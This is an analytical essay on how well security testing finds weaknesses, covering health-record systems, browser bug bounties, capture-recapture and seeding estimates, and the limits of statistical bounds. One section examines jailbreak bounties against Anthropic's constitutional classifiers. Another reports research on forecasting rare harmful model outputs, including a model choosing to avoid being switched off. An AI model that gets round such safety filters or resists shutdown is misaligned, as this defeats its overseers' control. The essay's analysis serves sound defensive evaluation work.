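Austin, in *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011), describes a more controlled comparison, which he also published with Laurie Williams. It covers OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR, two open-source programs that store patients' records, and four ways of testing them:

- In exploratory testing, people attacked the program by hand, guided by experience.
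- In systematic testing, people worked through a written plan of 137 tests.
- In automated penetration testing, a tool attacked the running program from outside.
- In static analysis, a tool searched the source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

Many of the tools' alerts were false alarms, so the researchers checked each one. The table gives the findings that remained and the hours people spent.

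| Method | OpenEMR findings | OpenEMR hours | Tolven findings | Tolven hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 12 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Systematic testing | 63 | 67 | 37 | 67 |
| Automated penetration testing | 710 | 10 | 22 | 1 |
| Static analysis | 1,321 | 40 | 50 | 18 |

Automated penetration testing produced by far the most findings per hour, with 71 on OpenEMR. Systematic testing looks slower than it was because 60 of its 67 hours went into developing a plan that served for both programs. Counting those 60 hours once gives 100 findings for both programs in about 74 hours, or 1.4 an hour. A third program would have needed six to eight more hours.

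The methods found very different things. Static analysis produced 1,371 real findings across the two programs. Exploratory testing also found five of them, automated penetration testing five, and systematic testing six. Together, the other three methods found at most 16 of the 1,371, or about 1 percent.

Missing code explains some of the difference between what systematic testing and static analysis found. Of the 100 failures that systematic testing found, 66 concerned the records a program should keep of who did what. If a programmer never wrote the code that records who opened a patient's file, static analysis has no faulty line to flag, but a tester who opens a file and then looks for the record notices immediately that it is missing.

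However, the researchers' way of counting probably exaggerates the difference. Static analysis found 989 SQL injections, in which an attacker's input makes the database run unintended commands, and automated penetration testing found 214. None appeared on both lists. But static analysis counted places in the code, while the penetration tool counted attacks on the running program, and OpenEMR sent all its database queries through one custom function that didn't check its input properly. Repairing that function might have removed entries from both lists, which would mean the tools had found the same mistake even though none of their entries matched.

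Two students who examined Tolven for a class, using both tools and manual tests, found several vulnerabilities that all four methods had missed. One attack worked in five input fields. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013) later added a third health-record program and again found little overlap between the methods' findings.

#### A larger repetition

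About a decade after the original study, *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) tried the same four kinds of testing on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. A large graduate class did much of the manual work. Static analysis again found the most vulnerabilities, 823, but the researchers rated only 142 as more severe. Exploratory testing found 185, of which 165 were more severe. Systematic testing found 37, and automated penetration testing found 23.

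The ranking by speed was nearly the reverse of the earlier one. Exploratory testing came first, with 2.2 vulnerabilities an hour, and automated penetration testing last, with 0.55. One reason is probably that many students with different ideas tried exploratory testing, whereas the earlier study had used a few researchers. The difference in how the studies counted vulnerabilities matters at least as much. The earlier study counted each correct alert, while Elder and colleagues merged alerts that pointed to the same vulnerability. This reduced 787 correct alerts from the automated penetration tools to 23 vulnerabilities, or one for every 34 alerts. If the same ratio applied to OpenEMR, its 710 findings would shrink to about 21, and the rate would fall from 71 an hour to about two.

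Under the stricter counting, static analysis still overlapped very little with the other methods, which found only one of its 823 vulnerabilities. The methods that attack the running program overlapped much more. Other methods also found 26 of the 37 vulnerabilities from systematic testing, and in the earlier study systematic testing had found all 12 of the vulnerabilities that exploratory testing found in OpenEMR. A developer who has already had outsiders attack the running program will probably learn more from having someone examine the code than from a second, similar attack.

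### Staff, hunters and attackers on two browsers

Staff and outsiders report browser vulnerabilities to the same public tracker, so their reports can be compared over many years. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* covers 25,358 valid reports on Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Outsiders sent 48 percent of the Chromium reports and 30 percent of the Firefox reports. The rest came from staff and their automated tools.

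Staff and outsiders found different types of vulnerability. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory it has already released. In Firefox, outsiders most often reported problems in the part that handles the structure of web pages, while staff most often reported problems in a part that speeds up JavaScript, the language web pages use to run programs. The differences are statistically significant, but with this many reports even a small difference would be. It is harder to say whether they reflect different skills, because outsiders look where rewards are offered and search for what the staff's tools have missed.

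The two groups also reported vulnerabilities in different versions of the software. In Chromium, 79 percent of outside reports concerned stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, compared with 50 percent of staff reports. Staff found a larger share of their vulnerabilities in development releases, before most users could be affected. Replacing one group with the other would therefore have changed when people found vulnerabilities as well as which ones they found.

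#### How often two people found the same vulnerability

The table gives the study's rediscovery rates, along with two things that affect them.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovered at least once | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until a fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

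The vulnerabilities left in Chromium's stable releases appear to have been harder to find than those in its development releases. People rediscovered twice as large a share of them, but stable releases had 6.5 times as many outside reporters, and each vulnerability stayed open 6.5 times as long. If the vulnerabilities had been equally easy to find, those extra chances would probably have raised the share more. The Firefox results suggest the same, because people rediscovered a smaller share of vulnerabilities in its stable releases even though those releases had more reporters.

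All four rates understate how often a second person could have found a vulnerability, because nobody else can find it once it is fixed. A hunter who notices that someone else found it first also has no reason to report it. On the other hand, vulnerabilities that are easy to find can attract many reports. Duplicates made up 15 percent of all Chromium reports and 21 percent of all Firefox reports.

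In Chromium, most rediscoveries came soon after the first report. An unfixed vulnerability had roughly a 1 percent chance of being rediscovered the day after that report, and by day 30 the daily chance had fallen to about a tenth of that. Adding up the study's fitted curve gives a total of about 6 or 7 percent over 30 days and 10 percent over 90 days, but these figures are rough because the study rounds the curve's starting value. Shortening a disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 would therefore prevent fewer rediscoveries than it would if the daily chance were constant. The decline probably means that the vulnerabilities still unfixed after a month are mostly hard to find. These data predate AI tools that could search a browser's code well, so current rates may be much higher.

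#### What attackers used

The researchers could identify only 37 vulnerabilities in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. They started from CISA's catalogue and searched the browsers' bug trackers for comments such as "exploited in the wild", so these counts exclude attacks that nobody noticed.

All 37 of the exploited Chromium vulnerabilities affected stable releases, as did 16 of the 18 in Firefox. Exploited vulnerabilities also tended to have higher severity ratings than those outsiders reported. In Chromium, about 71 percent were rated "high", compared with 45 percent of outside reports. In Firefox, 62.5 percent were rated "critical", compared with 26 percent. Memory-bounds errors were the most commonly exploited type in both browsers, and outsiders reported many of them too. But XPConnect, the Firefox component that attackers exploited most often, was fairly rare among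 outside reports.

The study concludes that bounty programs could do more to steer hunters towards the kinds of vulnerabilities attackers exploit. That may be good advice, but 55 cases are few, and the exploited group excludes any vulnerability that hunters reported early enough for it to be fixed before an attack. If hunters had found every dangerous vulnerability in one component and none in another, all the known attacks would have been on the second component. The hunters' findings would then look badly mismatched with the attacks because their work on the first component had succeeded. The severity ratings may also partly reflect the attacks, since a developer who learns that criminals are using a vulnerability has reason to rate it higher.

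### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters that check users' questions and a model's answers. The company trained them on AI-written examples based on a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Its main concern was universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because someone trying to build a weapon needs more than one answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two public attempts to find such a jailbreak.

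| | Bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week in February 2025 |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Filters | A prototype that also refused too many harmless requests | Apparently a later version that refused far fewer |
| Questions to answer | Ten | Eight, all on chemical weapons |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 | $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
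| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One |

Several of these changes could have made the demo easier. A prototype that blocks too much is presumably harder to get past, and eight questions are easier than ten. If a jailbreak has an independent 80 percent chance of working on each question, it works on all eight 17 percent of the time and on all ten 11 percent. The demo's questions also came from a single field, so one approach had to work on a narrower range of questions.

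Participants in the demo also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is much harder. The grader was a version of Claude that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. It made mistakes, mostly by refusing to grade, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for only 0.26 percent of submissions. The research paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reproduces instructions for a different kind of grading, in which an answer must cover a minimum number of topics from a prepared list, so "detailed" may have meant something slightly different in each test.

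Prizes probably mattered too. Anthropic launched the demo without prizes and announced them on the third day. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, so if the demo had closed then, its result would have matched the bounty's. Four participants passed all eight in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

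These explanations may all be unnecessary, because the difference between zero and one universal jailbreak could easily be chance. The two tests together produced one in about 6,700 hours. If that was the true rate in both, a 3,000-hour test would find none 64 percent of the time (e^(−3,000/6,700) ≈ 0.64). The results are therefore compatible with two equally strong systems, and the bounty alone was weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed.

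In a 2026 post about the next generation of the filters, Anthropic gave a different account of the bounty, writing that it had run a bug bounty program "in which one universal jailbreak was found". In its 2025 post, which it updated within days of the demo, Anthropic said the jailbreak was found in the demo and gave the winners' names and the dates, so that account is much more likely to be right. The demo's prize rules were on HackerOne, which may be why the company later thought of it as a bounty.

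The 2026 post also combines results from different versions. It reports that the filters cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent, but that figure comes from an automated test of 10,000 AI-written prompts on the improved version, not the prototype that survived the bounty. The test measured the filters' average effect well, but a low average success rate can't rule out a single jailbreak that works on everything.

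The first filters examined questions and answers separately, and testers found ways to make each look harmless alone. The new filters judge each answer together with its question. In tests by human attackers, this change cut the number of successful jailbreaks by more than half. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne, the British and American government institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system.

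Anthropic reports one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. Testers spent less than half as long on it as on the demo. If universal jailbreaks were as easy to find as in the demo, at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, testers would still have had a 63 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours.

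## Estimating what testers missed

A short list of findings can mean that a system has few weaknesses, or that the testers missed most of them. Suppose testers report three weaknesses in each of two programs. The first program contains four weaknesses, and the testers had a 75 percent chance of finding each. The second contains 60, and they had a 5 percent chance of finding each. The testers missed one weakness in the first program and 57 in the second. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs evidence of how likely the testers were to find any given weakness.

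### Comparing two teams' findings

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many of the animals they catch later carry a mark. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two teams that test the same system separately. If the first team finds n1 weaknesses, the second finds n2, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

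N = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose the teams find 40 and 30 weaknesses, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If it found the same share of all the weaknesses, its 30 findings are 30 percent of the total, so the system has about 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves about 42 unfound. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. The estimated total would be about 133 with 9 in common, and 75 with 16.

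The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find the first team's weaknesses than any others. This is often false because teams with the same tools and training look in the same places. If the system really has 100 weaknesses but shared methods raise the overlap to 20, the formula gives only 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so they would conclude that 10 remain when 50 do.

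The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are much harder to find than others, even when the teams work quite differently. Say 50 of the 100 are easy, and each team has a 70 percent chance of finding each one. The other 50 are hard, with a 5 percent chance. Each team finds about 38 weaknesses, about 25 appear on both lists, and the formula gives a total of 57. Together the teams have found about 50, so they expect about seven more, but about 50 remain, most of them hard.

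The estimate can be far too high when teams specialise in finding different kinds of vulnerability. In Elder and colleagues' tests of OpenMRS, static analysis found 823 vulnerabilities and exploratory testing found 185, with at most one in common, so the formula would give a total of at least 152,000. The overlap was tiny because each method could hardly find what the other found, so it can't be used to estimate the total.

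Researchers have tested capture-recapture on software inspections, in which several people read the same document and list its defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used records from software professionals at NASA. Six to eight of them had inspected each of eight versions of requirements documents, which contained 15 to 29 known defects apiece. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared the estimate from each team's lists with the true number of defects.

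The estimates were generally too low. With two or three inspectors, most formulas were typically off by more than 20 percent, and those that did better on average occasionally produced wild overestimates. The researchers recommend at least four inspectors and a formula that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others. By that standard, two firms testing the same product are too few for a reliable estimate, though the errors might differ for people who attack a running system instead of reading a document.

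Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates and that a correction based on experience helps. Few developers have enough records of similar tests to work out such a correction. Without one, they can treat the estimate from two similar teams as a rough minimum. An estimate of 42 remaining weaknesses is therefore a good reason to keep testing. Weaknesses may remain even when the estimate is zero, so that result is a poor reason to stop.

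### Planting weaknesses

Another way to measure a search is to plant weaknesses and see how many the testers find. Software engineers call this error seeding, and Briand and colleagues trace it to a proposal by Mills in 1972. If the developer plants S weaknesses, and the testers find s of them along with n natural ones, the estimated number of natural weaknesses is

N = n × S / s.

If testers find 15 of 20 planted weaknesses and 30 natural ones, the estimate is 40 natural weaknesses, with ten still unfound.

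The US military research agency DARPA planted vulnerabilities on a large scale for its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams entered systems that searched open-source software for vulnerabilities and repaired them without human help. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86 percent, and patched 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities and supplied patches for 11. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the competition, counts 25 real vulnerabilities and 12 patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave the number of planted vulnerabilities as 70, which the agency later corrected.

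DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, counting as a task any single success, such as a proof that a vulnerability exists, a patch, or a correct judgment of a report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or nearly $5,000 for each of the 72 different vulnerabilities DARPA counted.

Applying the seeding formula to DARPA's figures gives 18 × 63 / 54 = 21 real vulnerabilities, so the systems would have missed only three. With the later count of 25, the estimate is about 29, with four missed. Neither estimate is believable for 24 projects, some with hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. One of the projects, curl, confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026. Some of those may be newer than the competition, and the curl challenges covered only particular changes to its code, but the gap between 81 and either estimate is still very large.

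The planted vulnerabilities were probably easier to find than the natural ones. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing, which used no language model. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only four of the 23 in Java programs. In three of the C projects, the organisers had deliberately made most of the vulnerabilities easy to find, to test how well the systems could patch and recognise duplicates. Another 30 of the 63 were in marked sets of code changes, so the systems knew roughly where to look.

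Natural vulnerabilities in well-tested software are also the ones that earlier testing missed. The competition used projects set up for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software on a large scale. Years of such testing remove the easy vulnerabilities, but a newly planted one hasn't been through that testing and can still be easy to find.

A planted vulnerability can also be unusually hard to find. Triggering one in curl required input with a particular kind of encryption, which no system produced. Several misses had more to do with the systems' reliability than with their ability to search. Two of the leading systems stopped scoring partway through, perhaps because a single project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Misses like these lower s, which makes the estimate of natural vulnerabilities too high.

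Organisers can't avoid the problem by reusing real past vulnerabilities, because those may appear in a language model's training data. DARPA's organisers therefore wrote most of the planted vulnerabilities by hand, using old ones as inspiration.

### The chance that the next finding is new

A tester who can't plant anything can still learn from how often findings repeat. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

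chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f1 / n,

where n is the number of observations so far and f1 is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why, pick any of the n observations and imagine that it came last. It would have been new at that point only if nothing else in the record matched it, which is true of f1 of the n.

Suppose a program has received 45 valid reports, and 20 of them describe a weakness that nobody else reported. The chance that the next valid report describes a new weakness is 20/45, or about 44 percent, so the search is far from complete. If only two of the 45 were unique, the chance would be about 4 percent. Bug bounties distort this calculation because many rediscoveries go unrecorded, which makes findings look rarer than they are.

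*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, where a computer keeps complete records. In one example, a fuzzer tested a library that reads image files, and each path through the program's code counted as a kind.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
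| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The Good-Turing estimate showed that the search was far from finished after 12 hours and not going well after 24. The time since the last new path, taken alone, would have suggested the opposite in both cases.

The fuzzer ran 973 million inputs over a week without crashing the library. Böhme counted a crash as a new kind of result, so the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it produces anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also describes the estimated chance of finding something new as an upper bound on the chance of exposing an error when testing has exposed none.

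This bound covers only inputs the same fuzzer could produce from the same starting files, and only errors it can detect. Also, an attacker who reads the code doesn't have to choose inputs at random.

To apply the Good-Turing estimate to attacks on AI models, someone first has to decide which successful attacks are of the same kind. Successes in the 2026 prompt-injection competition rose in a straight line partly because reworded attacks counted as new successes. If every rewording also counted as a new kind of attack, the estimate would stay high even if the attackers had few new ideas left.

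### When no attempt succeeds

Testers who find nothing can still put a limit on how often attacks succeed. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n.

If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 1 percent. But at a rate just under 1 percent, a service that receives a million such attempts would still allow almost 10,000 to succeed. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need three million failures in a row.

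The bound holds only if future attempts resemble the tests. Attackers change their approach until something works, then reuse it. Nasr and colleagues used this method to break defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero.

Counting attempts can also exaggerate how much testers have tried. Testers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which the formula converts to an upper limit of one in 66,000 per attempt. But many of the attempts were presumably variations on the same ideas. If they amounted to 100 separate ideas (an invented figure), the limit would be 3 percent per idea, and an attacker with many new ideas could have a reasonable chance of success.

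### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

A test that records only success or failure leaves out how close a model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use that information to predict failures that a small test would probably miss.

For each test request, researchers estimate the chance that the model gives a harmful answer. They can put the same request to the model many times, or calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a particular harmful answer. They then use the ten requests with the highest chances to estimate how the maximum grows as the number of requests rises. The statistics of extreme values suggest that this growth follows a straight line on a suitable scale, and the researchers extend that line to the number of requests expected after release.

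Suppose the worst of 100 requests typically has a one in a million chance (10^−6) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A tester could easily see no harmful answer in 1,000 requests and still predict this much higher risk at 100,000.

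To test the method on misuse, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these requests to forecast the worst request in much larger samples. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86 percent for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones.

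A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 percent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 percent. But the 3/n bound would be even less informative here, because after 900 harmless answers it limits only the average failure rate, to about 0.3 percent, and gives no information about the worst request.

Jones and colleagues also point out that a model can be risky even if no single request is likely to cause harm. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86 percent.

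Most of the misuse tests counted only one exact sentence as the harmful answer, which reduces the computation needed but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time. They also tried it on unintended behaviour that involves no attacker, such as a model choosing to avoid being switched off. In these tests, forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

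These forecasts rely on the ten most dangerous requests in a small sample, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. Even the largest sets of requests were tiny compared with the billions that a popular model receives. Most importantly, the researchers assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the test. Their method therefore corrects for the small number of tests but, like the 3/n bound, does not account for attackers who adapt.

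### Does finding vulnerabilities make software safer?

The estimates so far assume that finding and fixing a weakness makes the system safer. Rescorla questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). When a finder reports a vulnerability, the patch also alerts attackers, and they attack users who haven't installed it. If the finder keeps quiet, no attack happens unless someone else finds the vulnerability.

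Let P be the cost of attacks after the vulnerability becomes public, S the cost of secret attacks before that, and r the chance that an attacker would rediscover an unreported vulnerability. Reporting it reduces the expected cost only if

r × (S + P) > P.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, r has to be above 80 percent. Rescorla thought it was much lower. The rate at which people found vulnerabilities in four operating systems didn't clearly fall as the software aged. That suggested a supply so large that two people would rarely find the same vulnerability, and removing a few would make little difference.

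In an email discussion that June, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that experts in a field tend to think alike and so tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this didn't follow.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, argued that Rescorla's data were too poor to settle the question. Rescorla's catalogue left out many vulnerabilities and often gave the wrong date for when one entered the code or was found. Ozment collected better data on the operating system OpenBSD and found signs that its supply of vulnerabilities was running down. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter used a larger data set and still found a decline, though it started later and was slower. The rate of discovery could also have fallen because fewer people were searching the old code, so even this evidence isn't conclusive.

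Ozment also looked for rediscovery directly, in Microsoft's security bulletins. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Ozment found 14 vulnerabilities, or 7.7 percent, with more than one finder. The paper's own rediscovery rates for browsers ranged from about 4 to 12 percent.

Two estimates from 2017 differ more sharply. Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a secret stockpile of vulnerabilities within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, put the yearly rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent. RAND studied vulnerabilities that their owners had turned into working attacks and kept secret, while Herr and colleagues used public records of bugs in products such as Chrome and Android. Many people search those products, and the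 records include bugs that are easier to find, so a higher rate is unsurprising. Neither study could count people who found a vulnerability and told no one.

Under Rescorla's condition, if r is 5.7 percent, reporting is worthwhile only if secret attacks do more than 16 times as much harm as public ones. If r is 20 percent, the threshold falls to four times. But an unreported vulnerability can stay in use for much longer than a year. At a constant 5.7 percent a year, the chance of rediscovery within ten years is 44 percent, which lowers the threshold to about 1.3 times. The true chance may be lower, since rediscovery in Chromium became less likely over time. Automatic updates also weaken Rescorla's argument, because they reduce the number of users still exposed after a patch.

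### Do AI tools make rediscovery more likely?

Many people who search code with AI tools use the same few models, so they may find the same vulnerabilities. In the AI Cyber Challenge, about 94 percent of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The maintainers of one project found and fixed one of the 18 real vulnerabilities in parallel with the competition. The burst of PHP2Shell reports in August 2026 may be another example of people finding the same vulnerabilities.

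However, two people with the same model may not find the same things, because its searches vary from run to run. Anthropic needed about a thousand searches to find the 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD. If each search has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, someone else has a 1 percent chance of finding it with ten searches and a 63 percent chance with a thousand, which cost less than $20,000. Rediscovery may therefore have become much more likely among well-funded searchers than among casual ones. The published rates predate these tools, so they can't show how large the change is.

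More frequent rediscovery would weaken Rescorla's case against reporting vulnerabilities, but it would also make capture-recapture harder to use. If two hired firms rely on the same model, their lists may overlap heavily because the model finds the same kinds of mistake for both, and the developer will think few weaknesses remain. A second team that uses a different model, or mostly works by hand, would make the comparison more informative.
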